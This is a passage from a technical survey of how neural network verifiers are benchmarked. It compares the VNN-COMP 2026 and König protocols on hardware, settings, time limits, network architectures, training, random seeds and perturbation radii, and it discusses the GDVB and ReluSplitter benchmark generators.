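A verifier's result depends on the machine, settings and time limit as well as the algorithm. Two well-documented protocols are nearly opposite. Ladner and colleagues report that the VNN-COMP 2026 organizers ran every tool on a rented cloud machine, with settings supplied by the tool's developers. König ran eight verifiers on a computing cluster without changing their settings.

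| Condition | VNN-COMP 2026 | König |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Any that a team submits | Eight complete verifiers |
| Settings | Chosen by the developers | Defaults |
| CPU tools | 64 virtual processors, 256 GB | One core, 3 GB |
| GPU tools | Usually an A10G GPU with 24 GB, plus 32 virtual processors | A GTX 1080 Ti GPU with 11 GB |
| Time per instance | Averages from 20 seconds to an hour, depending on the benchmark | 3,600 seconds |
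| Input files | Each tool reads the standard formats | A translator for CPU tools only |

### Which tools to admit

König started with a list of twelve verifiers. To qualify, a tool had to be complete, and it had to either work with DNNV, a translation program, or have finished in the top five of the 2021 or 2022 competition. König excluded three qualifying tools because newer ones had replaced them, as Marabou had replaced Reluplex. König also excluded MIPVerify because DNNV couldn't run local robustness properties on it, a limitation unrelated to the quality of its algorithm.

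The competition has no such filter. Its 2026 entrants included SuperSimple, which is incomplete by design, and SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers are not proofs. Marabou, MN-BaB, BaDNB and VeriNet, which make up half of König's list, did not enter, so the 2026 ranking is not evidence for or against them.

The competing teams also help choose the benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and into the extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2026 there were 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, all of them scored. Teams earn no points on benchmarks they skip. Bright, a verifier still under development, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, and it entered 11 benchmarks. For someone verifying only small networks of those two types, its total score understates its usefulness, because the total also covers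 transformers and other networks.

### Giving every tool the same problem

The competition uses ONNX files for networks and VNN-LIB files for properties. ONNX is a general exchange format that stores a network's layers and weights. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property. For the two-neuron example of the previous section, where the task was to prove that the output stays below 1.1 for inputs from −1 to 1, the file in version 1.0 of the format would be:

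```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.1))
```

A robustness file has one pair of input limits per pixel. Its last line becomes a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold: class 1 scores at least as high as the true class, or class 2 does, and so on.

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no precise definition and no standard parser (the code that reads VNN-LIB files). Every team wrote its own, and the parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. The format also couldn't express some properties, such as those involving two networks. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, and ready-made parsers exist in several programming languages. Every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both versions, while four extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0. SobolBox reads only version 1.0, so it could not run on those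 four, even if its search method could have handled them. Agate's own parser did not accept strict inequalities.

DNNV reads an ONNX network and a property, translates both into the format a particular verifier accepts, runs the verifier and returns the answer in a standard form. This lets researchers use old tools that don't support VNN-LIB. König ran all five CPU tools through DNNV 0.4.8 but ran the three GPU tools directly because DNNV does not support them. This puts some CPU tools at a disadvantage. König notes that DNNV's version of VeriNet lags behind the standalone one, so the results may understate VeriNet's performance.

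### Default or tuned settings

Most verifiers have dozens of settings. *Merge branch 'feature/michele/abcrown-config' into 'master'*, a change to a software repository by Alberti, gives an example configuration of α,β-CROWN for ACAS Xu. It turns off the quick incomplete attempt at the start, computes bounds with plain CROWN and processes 1,000 cases at a time on the GPU. It also makes neurons share slopes, which produces slightly looser bounds according to a comment in the file. These choices may suit a network with five inputs and 300 neurons, but there is no reason to expect them to suit an image classifier.

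Competition teams have time to find such settings. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts, more than seven weeks apart. However, VNN-COMP's website asks benchmark proposers to generate instances from a random seed, and in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, teams had to fix their settings before the final test sets became public. Developers can therefore tune to a benchmark's networks and type of property, but usually not to the particular images. ACAS Xu is an exception, because its ten properties have been public for years.

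Some teams use this freedom much more than others. NNV's developers choose a sequence of methods for each benchmark. Agate's developer only reduced the batch size for large models. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. It finished second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, so a verifier can do well in the competition without benchmark-specific settings.

Settings alone can still make a large difference to speed. König, van Rijn and Hoos studied MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers that use a MIP solver. They kept each verifier's encoding of the problem and used automated search to find a portfolio of solver configurations, a small set that works well together. This reduced CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. If a study tunes its own MIP-based verifier but runs a rival with default settings, a severalfold lead could come entirely from the tuning.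 Those factors are the best cases, though, and GPU branch-and-bound tools may gain more or less because they have different settings.

The two protocols measure different kinds of performance. A competition result shows how well a tool performs when its developers know the benchmark and have weeks to prepare. König's results are closer to what an engineer gets after downloading a tool and running it, and König considers both views valid. Default settings aren't neutral either, because developers choose them and may have had particular networks in mind. SuperSimple's result in the 2026 competition is rough evidence of the second kind of performance. Its developer entered it partly to show what a non-expert could achieve with simple techniques and modest hardware, and it finished ninth of thirteen.

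A third option is to tune every tool with the same effort. Nobody seems to have done this for a broad set of verifiers, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, did it for methods that train networks to be easy to verify. They gave an automatic optimizer the same evaluation budget for every method. For most methods, it found settings that beat the published results, and recent progress looked smaller than it had in the original papers. Uneven tuning can distort verifier comparisons too, because developers usually know their own tool's settings far better than those of the baselines.

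### Time, memory and start-up

The two time limits look very different. In the competition, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the limits for a benchmark should total no more than six hours. That allows six instances of an hour each, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes. Two regular benchmarks in 2026 had larger budgets, of 11.5 and 15 hours. The benchmark cora_2024, which contains nine fully connected image classifiers, has 180 instances in 1.5 hours, or about 30 seconds each, while König allowed 120 times as long per instance.

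However, the competition's CPU machine has 64 virtual processors, each usually one of the two threads of a physical core. A tool that uses all of them for 30 seconds gets 1,920 processor-seconds, more than half of König's 3,600. How the two protocols compare for a given tool therefore depends on how well the tool can split a single instance across processors. A star-set verifier such as nnenum can send different sets to different cores, so König's one-core rule removes one of its main advantages. A program that runs mostly on one core would get about 30 useful seconds on the competition machine, compared with an hour under König's protocol.

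Long time limits can add many hours of computation, because a tool uses the full limit on every instance it fails to decide. König's 79 networks, with 100 images each, give 7,900 instances, so a tool that timed out on all of them under a one-hour limit would run for 7,900 hours at a single radius. The time budgets for all 30 benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 add up to 147.5 hours per tool. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos worked on reducing running time by stopping runs that are likely to time out.

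König's 3 GB memory limit matches the cluster's hardware, since each machine had 32 cores and 94 GB, or just under 3 GB per core. The limit affected nnenum most. On 2,500 instances with ReLU networks trained on MNIST, nnenum ran out of memory 746 times and never timed out. When König raised the limit to 30 GB, the memory failures disappeared, but nnenum timed out on 667 instances and settled only 79 more. Most of the instances that had run out of memory were therefore also too hard for nnenum to finish in an hour.

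Start-up time matters when limits are short. A program that takes five seconds to load its libraries loses a quarter of a 20-second limit before it does any verification, but almost none of a one-hour limit. The competition organizers measure start-up time by running each tool on trivial networks and taking the shortest time as its overhead. This overhead affects scores only through the adjusted time limits, because a correct answer earns the same points regardless of speed.

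Conditions in individual papers vary even more. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports running an extension of α,β-CROWN with 96 CPU cores, an A100 GPU and 128 GB of memory. Its solved counts can't be compared fairly with those in a table from König's cluster, though its own comparison of α,β-CROWN with and without the extension is fair if both versions ran on the same machine.

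### Comparing CPU and GPU tools at equal cost

Comparing a CPU core with a GPU under the same time limit is unfair because the GPU costs far more to run. A 32-core machine can also run a CPU tool on 32 instances at once, one per core, while a GPU tool typically uses the whole GPU for a single instance.

The competition deals with this by letting each team choose among three Amazon machines of roughly equal cost:

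| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

In 2026, ten tools ran on the g5 and three on the m5, and no team chose the p3. The m5 has no GPU but has 64 processors, twice as many as the g5. NNV's team chose the g5 although only the tool's probabilistic method uses the GPU, so its exact methods had half the processors they would have had on the m5. The equal-cost rule covers only the machine, and several tools also need a Gurobi or MATLAB licence, which an ordinary user may have to pay for.

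König kept the hardware as it was and adjusted the time. As stand-ins for the cluster's machines, König took two Amazon machines, one without a GPU at \$0.0464 an hour and one with a GPU at \$2.176 an hour. The ratio of the prices is

$$\frac{2.176}{0.0464}\approx 46.9,$$

so an hour on the CPU machine costs as much as $3600/46.9\approx 77$ seconds on the GPU machine. König therefore counted an instance as solved by a GPU tool only if the tool had finished within about 77 seconds, while the CPU tools kept their full hour.

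This factor depends on several assumptions. The running times come from one set of machines and the prices from another. A GPU machine at half the price would have doubled the GPU tools' allowance to about 154 seconds. The memory limit also affects the factor, since König passed over a cheaper single-core CPU machine for having only 2 GB. König describes the analysis as illustrative.

The exact factor hardly affects the number of instances solved. The table shows the results for ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, with 2,500 instances per dataset.

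| GPU tool | MNIST, 3,600 s | MNIST, 77 s | CIFAR-10, 3,600 s | CIFAR-10, 77 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,245 | 1,828 | 1,819 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 2,083 | 1,639 | 1,622 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 1,171 | 2,332 | 2,217 |

Cutting the GPU tools' time by 98% reduced their solved instances by at most 5%, because they solve most instances within seconds or not at all. The best CPU tools, with their full hour, solved 1,799 instances on MNIST (VeriNet) and 915 on CIFAR-10 (Neurify). The adjustment did not change which GPU tools ranked above or below these CPU tools. The same figures suggest that tuning a tool to run ten times faster may still add few solved instances, unless many of them lie close to the time limit.

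However, totals can hide what the CPU tools contribute. With the cost adjustment and all nine of König's radii combined, Marabou solved the most MNIST instances that no other tool could solve, among both CPU and GPU tools. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore still have a reason to run it alongside a GPU tool.

### When a tool can't process the network

A verifier that doesn't support one of a network's layers usually stops with an error. If the results table shows only the number of solved instances, this looks the same as a failed proof attempt. In König's results, for example, MN-BaB returned an error on each of 600 MNIST instances with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. The results list it with no solved instances and an average running time of 3,600 seconds, because König assigned the maximum time to every unsolved instance. A reader who saw only that row would think MN-BaB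 had tried for an hour on each instance. König describes MN-BaB as able to handle tanh, so the failure seems to lie in the implementation or in how it reads these networks.

König tried to prevent such cases by sorting the networks into four groups (ReLU, ReLU with max pooling, tanh and sigmoid) and running each verifier only on the groups it supports. Max pooling is a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Many tools still failed on networks in groups they nominally support, even though every network was in ONNX format.

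Sometimes the cause is as small as the shape of the input. Neurify accepts images as arrays with two or four dimensions, and many of the MNIST networks expect three. The pixel values are the same in either case. Of Neurify's 2,500 runs on ReLU networks trained on MNIST, 1,000 ended in an error other than a timeout or lack of memory. König attributes these failures mainly to the input shape. Neurify solved 871 instances, which can be expressed in two ways:

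$$\frac{871}{2500}\approx 35\%,\qquad \frac{871}{2500-1000}\approx 58\%.$$

The first figure is the result a user with this set of networks would get. The second is a better estimate of how well the algorithm performs on networks the tool can read. A useful report gives both, along with the share of instances the tool could process (60% here). It also lists timeouts, memory failures and other errors separately, since each has a different remedy.

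The 58% still can't be compared with VeriNet's 72% on all 2,500 instances, because the 1,000 instances missing from Neurify's figure may be easier or harder than the rest. The two algorithms can be compared only on networks that both can process. To find those networks, a researcher can first run every tool on every network with a radius close to zero, where a proof should be easy. An error in these runs almost certainly comes from the software, and the researcher can fix it or record the network as unsupported before the timed runs.

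Bugs, like missing layers, can lower a verifier's ranking. Agate finished last in the 2026 competition, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. He has since fixed the bug, and Agate's ranking is a poor guide to how well its method works.

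## Choosing the network architectures

Most comparisons of verifiers use a few families of networks that verifier developers published with their own tools. König collected 79 networks from public repositories. Sixty came from ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, which is itself a verifier, and the other 19 came from five other verification projects and the competition.

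### The networks that recur

The size of a fully connected network follows from its layer widths. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ neurons has $nm$ weights and $m$ biases. The 7×250 network in the competition's CORA benchmark has seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, so its MNIST version has

$$(784\cdot 250+250)+6\,(250\cdot 250+250)+(250\cdot 10+10)=575{,}260$$

parameters. The table applies the same calculation to the other fully connected networks. For ConvBig, a convolutional network from the ERAN collection, the figures come from Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*.

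| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6 hidden layers of 50 | 300 | 13,305 | 5 |
| MNIST 256×2 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 512 | 269,322 | 784 |
| MNIST 256×4 | 4 hidden layers of 256 | 1,024 | 400,906 | 784 |
| MNIST 256×6 | 6 hidden layers of 256 | 1,536 | 532,490 | 784 |
| CORA 7×250, MNIST | 7 hidden layers of 250 | 1,750 | 575,260 | 784 |
| CORA 7×250, CIFAR-10 or SVHN | 7 hidden layers of 250 | 1,750 | 1,147,260 | 3,072 |
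| ERAN ConvBig, MNIST | 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 48,074 | 1,974,762 | 784 |

The three 256-wide networks come from earlier editions of VNN-COMP and differ only in depth. CORA's developers produced nine networks by training one architecture in three ways on each of three datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers). ERAN's fully connected MNIST networks range from 3×50 to 4×1024, or from about 45,000 to 4 million parameters if the first number counts only hidden layers. The larger ones exceed the million-parameter limit used here for small networks, as does ConvBig.

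ERAN's other convolutional networks include ConvSmall and ConvMed. König's collection contains 18 versions of ConvMed, covering three training methods, three activation functions and two datasets. It also contains 18 versions of the fully connected 6×500 network, so these two architectures account for 36 of the 79 networks.

The OVAL networks are three CIFAR-10 classifiers called base, wide and deep. They come from the OVAL framework, which also includes the verifier BaDNB. CNN-7 is a newer convolutional architecture used for certified training, and the 2026 competition included a standard and a wider version of it. The report by Ladner and colleagues omits this benchmark from its overview of network sizes, so a reader would have to get the parameter counts from the network files.

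Reuse makes results from different papers easier to compare, but it also makes many results depend on the same few sets of weights. Of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, 15 have a year between 2022 and 2024 in their names. Two of the six extended benchmarks apply new kinds of properties to ACAS Xu. König's list also seems to count some networks twice. It includes the three OVAL networks and three networks from Marabou's repository that have the same names plus "simp". Two other CIFAR-10 networks appear in both an original and a simplified form. If the simplified versions compute the same functions, a verifier that suits these five networks gets credit twice for each.

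### Why parameter count is a poor guide

TLLVerifyBench, a competition benchmark, has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Many of the weights are zero because the networks stack separate computation paths into ordinary fully connected layers. A verifier can handle these networks by splitting a two-dimensional input box. Networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark have at most 35,000 parameters and a single hidden layer, but they encode 3-SAT puzzles, like the networks in the NP-completeness proof. The puzzles are random and have up to 100 variables.

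In convolutional networks, by contrast, the parameter count understates the number of neurons, because many neurons share each weight. ConvBig has about half as many parameters as ERAN's 4×1024 network but nearly twelve times as many neurons. A larger input can also raise the parameter count without adding neurons. The CIFAR-10 version of CORA's network has twice as many parameters as the MNIST version but the same 1,750 neurons, and all the extra weights are in the first layer.

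For most methods, the number of unstable neurons at the chosen radius is more informative. In the first hidden layer this is easy to calculate. If a neuron has weights $w$ and its input is $z_0$ for the original image, then over the box its input ranges from $z_0-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ to $z_0+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The neuron is therefore unstable exactly when

$$|z_0| < \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

A neuron with $z_0=0.5$ and 784 weights with an average absolute value of 0.05 has $\|w\|_1=39.2$, so it becomes unstable once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.013. With five inputs and weights of the same size, $\|w\|_1$ would be 0.25, and the neuron would stay stable up to a radius of 2. If training had halved the 784 weights without changing $z_0$, the threshold would double to about 0.026. Stability therefore depends on the radius, the number of inputs and the training, but of these a parameter count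 reflects only the number of inputs.

In later layers, the exact ranges are hard to compute, so the count of unstable neurons depends on the bounding method. Interval bounds classify more neurons as unstable than optimized linear bounds do, so a count means little unless the method is given. The count is also only a worst-case measure of the splitting required because, as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out, one split can make other neurons stable.

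Depth affects verification time even when the number of neurons stays the same. Xu, Shriver and colleagues spread 256 neurons over one, two or four layers of an MNIST classifier and found that the verifier Planet could take longer on the deeper networks. With full-size images, the one-layer version would have about 204,000 parameters and the four-layer version about 63,000, so the network with fewer parameters can take longer to verify.

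The same experiments varied other factors one at a time, including the layer type, activation function, input dimension and radius. Each affected at least one verifier, but not always the same one. For example, changing the input dimension affected how many properties the verifier BaB could settle but made no difference to Reluplex. The experiments tested whether each factor mattered in any case, so they don't show which factors matter most.

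A comparison should therefore report each network's parameter count, depth, activation function and training method, as well as the number of unstable neurons at each radius and how that number was bounded. It should also report how many inputs can change. For example, the VGGNet16 benchmark has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but some of its properties allow changes to only one pixel.

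### How training changes the problem

Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, depending on how they were trained. Standard training minimizes the error on unaltered images. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each image and minimizes the error on the altered version. Certified training computes an upper bound on the error over the whole box, often from interval bounds, and minimizes that bound. König's collection includes the MNIST version of ConvSmall trained in each of these three ways, with DiffAI used for certified training.

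Training affects both how robust a network is and how easily a verifier can prove it. Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied the critical $\varepsilon$ of individual images, the largest radius at which the network is still robust. They found that adversarial training significantly improved the distribution of these values in most cases.

The experiments by Salman and colleagues described earlier show the second effect. Their three MNIST networks had the same architecture, but the MIP solver could determine the exact robust error only for the one trained with LP-based bounds.

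The radius used in training matters as well. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's timeouts on CNN-7 networks that certified training had prepared for two different radii on CIFAR-10:

| Training and test radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts among 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |

The second network had far fewer timeouts than the first, even though its box had four times the radius. This is partly because it misclassifies more images, and those need no proof. But timeouts also fell as a share of correctly classified images, from 7.9% to 2.3%, probably because training for a large radius keeps the network's bounds tight. That training also greatly reduces accuracy.

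How a network was trained can affect which tools look good. If its bounds are already tight, a simple bound-propagation tool can prove many properties without splitting, and a sophisticated branch-and-bound tool has little advantage. The branch-and-bound tool has more room to outperform the simple one on an ordinarily trained network, if the radius is small enough for it to finish.

### The effect of the random seed

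Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so repeating it with a different random seed gives a different network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much certified robustness varies with the seed. They trained ten networks on MNIST and ten on a NASA dataset for detecting frost in images of Mars, changing only the seed. All 20 were four-layer ResNets, which are convolutional networks with extra connections that skip layers. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars data. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

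| Dataset | Radius | Mean proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified robustness at a radius of 0.007 varied about 500 times as much.

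Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. On MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6%, so the differences come from the networks rather than the choice of images. On the Mars data it ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%. Chance may explain much of the Mars result. Even if ten networks were equally robust overall, their scores on 100 images could have a standard deviation of up to 5 points, close to the spread Le and Cao found at most radii.

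The MNIST figure of 28.9 points is less extreme than it looks, because the mean score drops by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to the radius. Networks that differ slightly in the radius they can tolerate can therefore score very differently at a fixed radius. Very roughly, a spread of 0.001 in that tolerance, or about 15% of the radius, would be enough to produce this figure. Reporting results at several radii would show this.

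Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, well below their standard deviation on MNIST. However, they trained their networks without a robustness objective. Certified training controls the bounds directly, so its results may vary less between seeds.

Verifier comparisons need more than one network per architecture to show the effect of the architecture. If a verifier proves 80% of images robust on a 256×2 network and 50% on a 256×4 network, the cause could be the depth or the seed. CORA's nine networks also come from a single evaluation run, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the seed. Even ten seeds leave a lot of uncertainty, because with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the mean of ten networks has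 a standard error of about 9 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take more than 90 networks.

Comparing two verifiers is easier than comparing two architectures, because both verifiers can run on the same networks. A researcher can subtract one verifier's score from the other's on each network and check how much the difference varies across seeds. Le and Cao used only one verifier, so their results don't show whether the ranking of verifiers changes with the seed. They also counted only proofs, so some of the spread in their results may come from networks that are equally robust but harder to verify.

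### Covering combinations of factors with GDVB

Networks from public collections differ in many ways at once, and some combinations of size, depth and layer type never occur. Xu, Shriver and colleagues built GDVB, a tool that fills such gaps. It starts from one network and one property, called the seed problem, and generates variants of it. It can vary the number of neurons, the numbers of fully connected and convolutional layers, the input dimension, the range of input values, and the size and location of the property's input region.

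Each factor has five or six levels, usually percentages of the original value. That allows 112,500 combinations, far too many to train and verify. GDVB instead uses a covering array, a small set of combinations in which every pair of levels from two different factors occurs at least once. With three factors at two levels each, four networks are enough instead of eight:

| Network | Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
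|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of 100% and 50%. The tool also lets the user exclude combinations that make no sense, such as a network with no layers.

GDVB then builds each network by removing layers or scaling their widths, and trains it by distillation, meaning the new network learns to reproduce the original's outputs. It produced 30 problems from ConvBig. The researchers trained five copies of each network with different random seeds, and running nine verifiers on all of them took about 402 hours of computation. The results showed that the ranking of verifiers can depend on the architecture. Reluplex seemed to do better than Planet on small, fully connected networks, and Planet did better on networks with convolutional layers or more neurons.

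Covering every pair does not isolate the effect of each factor. In the four-network example, network 2 differs from network 1 in both kinds of layer, so either difference could explain a longer running time. To find the cause, a researcher has to run further tests that change one factor at a time, which GDVB can also generate. GDVB's factors do not include the training method. They also exclude the activation function, because in 2020 ERAN was the only tested tool that supported anything other than ReLU.

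Xu, Shriver and colleagues also warn that a benchmark limited to networks with fewer than 1,000 neurons would give many verifiers similar scores, even if a broader benchmark could separate them. ACAS Xu and the 256×2 network both fall below that size.

### Adding unstable neurons with ReluSplitter

GDVB's variants are new functions, so nobody knows in advance which properties they satisfy. Li and Nguyen's ReluSplitter, introduced in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), instead makes a network harder to verify without changing its output for any input. The correct answer for every property therefore stays the same, and the modified network needs no training.

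The method replaces a stable neuron with three new ones. In Li and Nguyen's example, a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z=x_1+x_2+1$, where $x_1$ lies between 1 and 4 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. Its input $z$ ranges from 3 to 7, so the neuron is always active and causes no approximation error. ReluSplitter picks an offset within that range, here 4.5, and creates two neurons that change state there:

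$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(z-4.5),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(4.5-z).$$

The input of $a$ ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of $b$ from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. A third neuron in an added layer combines them:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+4.5).$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$ for every $t$, $a-b$ equals $z-4.5$, and the third neuron returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ as before. At $x_1=x_2=1$, for example, $z=3$, $a=0$ and $b=1.5$, so the result is $0-1.5+4.5=3$.

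A verifier that encloses $a$ and $b$ separately loses this exact relation. The upper line for $a$ is $0.625(z-3)$, and the lower line for $b$ can be $0.375(4.5-z)$. Substituting both gives

$$a-b+4.5 \;\le\; 0.625(z-3)-0.375(4.5-z)+4.5 \;=\; z+0.9375 .$$

The matching lower bound is $z-0.9375$. The verifier's bounds on this value were exact before, but now have an error of up to 0.94 in either direction, which later layers can amplify. The general method also multiplies the weights of $a$ and $b$ by random factors, and the third neuron divides them out. In a convolutional layer, ReluSplitter has to replace a whole filter, because the filter's neurons share weights. It chooses the offset that makes as many of these neurons as possible unstable.

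The extra neurons also make the network larger, which could by itself slow a verifier down. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control version with the same number of added neurons but no added instability. The table gives average and median running times on 41 instances with the competition's 256-wide MNIST networks, expressed as multiples of the time on the original network.

| Verifier | Control, average | Destabilized, average | Destabilized, median |
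|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |

Verifying the control networks took at most 58% longer on average, while verifying the destabilized ones took more than six times as long. This is direct evidence that unstable neurons affect verification time more than network size does. The medians are much lower because many instances were so easy that loading the software took most of the time. On ACAS Xu, the destabilized networks did not slow α,β-CROWN down on average, possibly because a tool can split the five inputs instead of the neurons.

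The modified networks can reveal differences between verifiers that the originals cannot. All four verifiers solved the 41 original instances, but each timed out on between 0 and 13 of the destabilized versions. Only NeuralSAT had no timeouts, and Nguyen is also one of its developers, so an independent repetition would be useful.

The added difficulty is also somewhat artificial. Neurons $a$ and $b$ are mirror images. Except at the point where both are zero, exactly one of them is active, so only two of their four combinations of states can occur. A verifier that recognized this pattern could merge the three neurons back into one. A high score on these networks could then reflect good preprocessing and be weak evidence of performance on networks whose unstable neurons come from training. The 2026 competition's ReluSplitter benchmark also starts from older networks, including ACAS Xu, the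 MNIST family and the OVAL networks, so it makes familiar functions harder to verify but adds no new ones.

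## Choosing the datasets, test inputs and perturbation sizes

Testing a network's robustness requires choosing which inputs to test and how much they may change. These choices largely determine how many instances verifiers can prove robust, find counterexamples for or leave undecided, and therefore which part of a verifier the comparison tests.

### What the common datasets yield

The table shows the mix for several kinds of data. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows come from König and count an instance as settled if any of the three GPU tools settled it. The other rows come from the 2026 results in Ladner and colleagues and give the counts for the tool that settled the most instances.

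| Data | Inputs | Allowed change | Instances | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU networks | 784 | 0.012 | 2,500 | 2,180 | 128 | 192 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU networks | 3,072 | 0.012 | 2,500 | 102 | 2,262 | 136 |
| CORA benchmark (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10) | 784 or 3,072 | Not in the report | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
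| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 1/255 | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | A range per input | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 2 to 6 | The whole state space | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

König used the same radius, 0.012 (about 3/255), on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the tools verified 87% of the MNIST instances and falsified 90% of the CIFAR-10 ones. This is partly because CIFAR-10 images have more inputs, and small changes to many inputs add up. If the weights have the same average size, changing all 3,072 CIFAR-10 inputs can shift a first-layer neuron 3.9 times as far as changing all 784 MNIST inputs. A radius of 0.012 on CIFAR-10 can then shift the neuron as far as a radius of 0.047 on MNIST.

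Training widens the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 because most of König's adversarially trained MNIST networks used a training radius of 0.1 or 0.3, at least eight times the test radius of 0.012, while several of the CIFAR-10 networks used 2/255 (0.0078), which is smaller than the test radius. Test radii for MNIST range from 0.004 in König's study to 0.1 in the experiments by Salman and colleagues. CIFAR-10 studies mostly use 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255.

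SVHN images have the same dimensions as CIFAR-10 images. The competition's summary pools SVHN with two other datasets, so it doesn't show the mix for SVHN alone. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, each with 64×64 pixels and three colour channels, or 12,288 values. The table lists 9,408 inputs, which equals 56×56×3, so the network presumably takes a cropped image.

Control problems usually use input sets that cover a large part of the system's operating range, rather than a small radius around a test image. In Cersyve, a set of safety checks for controllers, the input sets cover the whole range. Because the networks have few inputs to split, the best tools settled every instance in both control benchmarks in the table.

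Proposers can't always predict how many of their properties will be false. In TLLVerifyBench, the benchmark with two-input networks, each property says that the output is above or below a random number, with the direction also chosen at random. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the number is about as likely to lie inside the network's output range as outside it, which biases the set towards counterexamples. A number inside the range always gives a counterexample, and a number outside does so half the time, so about 24 of the 32 properties should be false. In 2026, every tool that settled all 32 found counterexamples for only 12. It is therefore better to count the true and false properties after the runs than to infer the mix from the design.

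### Writing the radius on the right scale

Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where a radius of 2/255, or 0.00784, allows a change of two brightness levels. Many networks then normalize each colour channel by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean cancels when two inputs are compared, but the standard deviation does not:

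$$\left|\frac{x'-\mu}{\sigma}-\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right|=\frac{|x'-x|}{\sigma}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

Typical standard deviations for CIFAR-10 are 0.247 for red, 0.2435 for green and 0.2616 for blue. On the normalized scale, a radius of 2/255 becomes

$$\frac{0.00784}{0.247}\approx 0.0318,\qquad \frac{0.00784}{0.2435}\approx 0.0322,\qquad \frac{0.00784}{0.2616}\approx 0.0300 .$$

The box now has different widths for different colours. A VNN-LIB file can describe this box exactly because it gives limits for each input separately, but a tool that accepts only one radius for the whole image can't.

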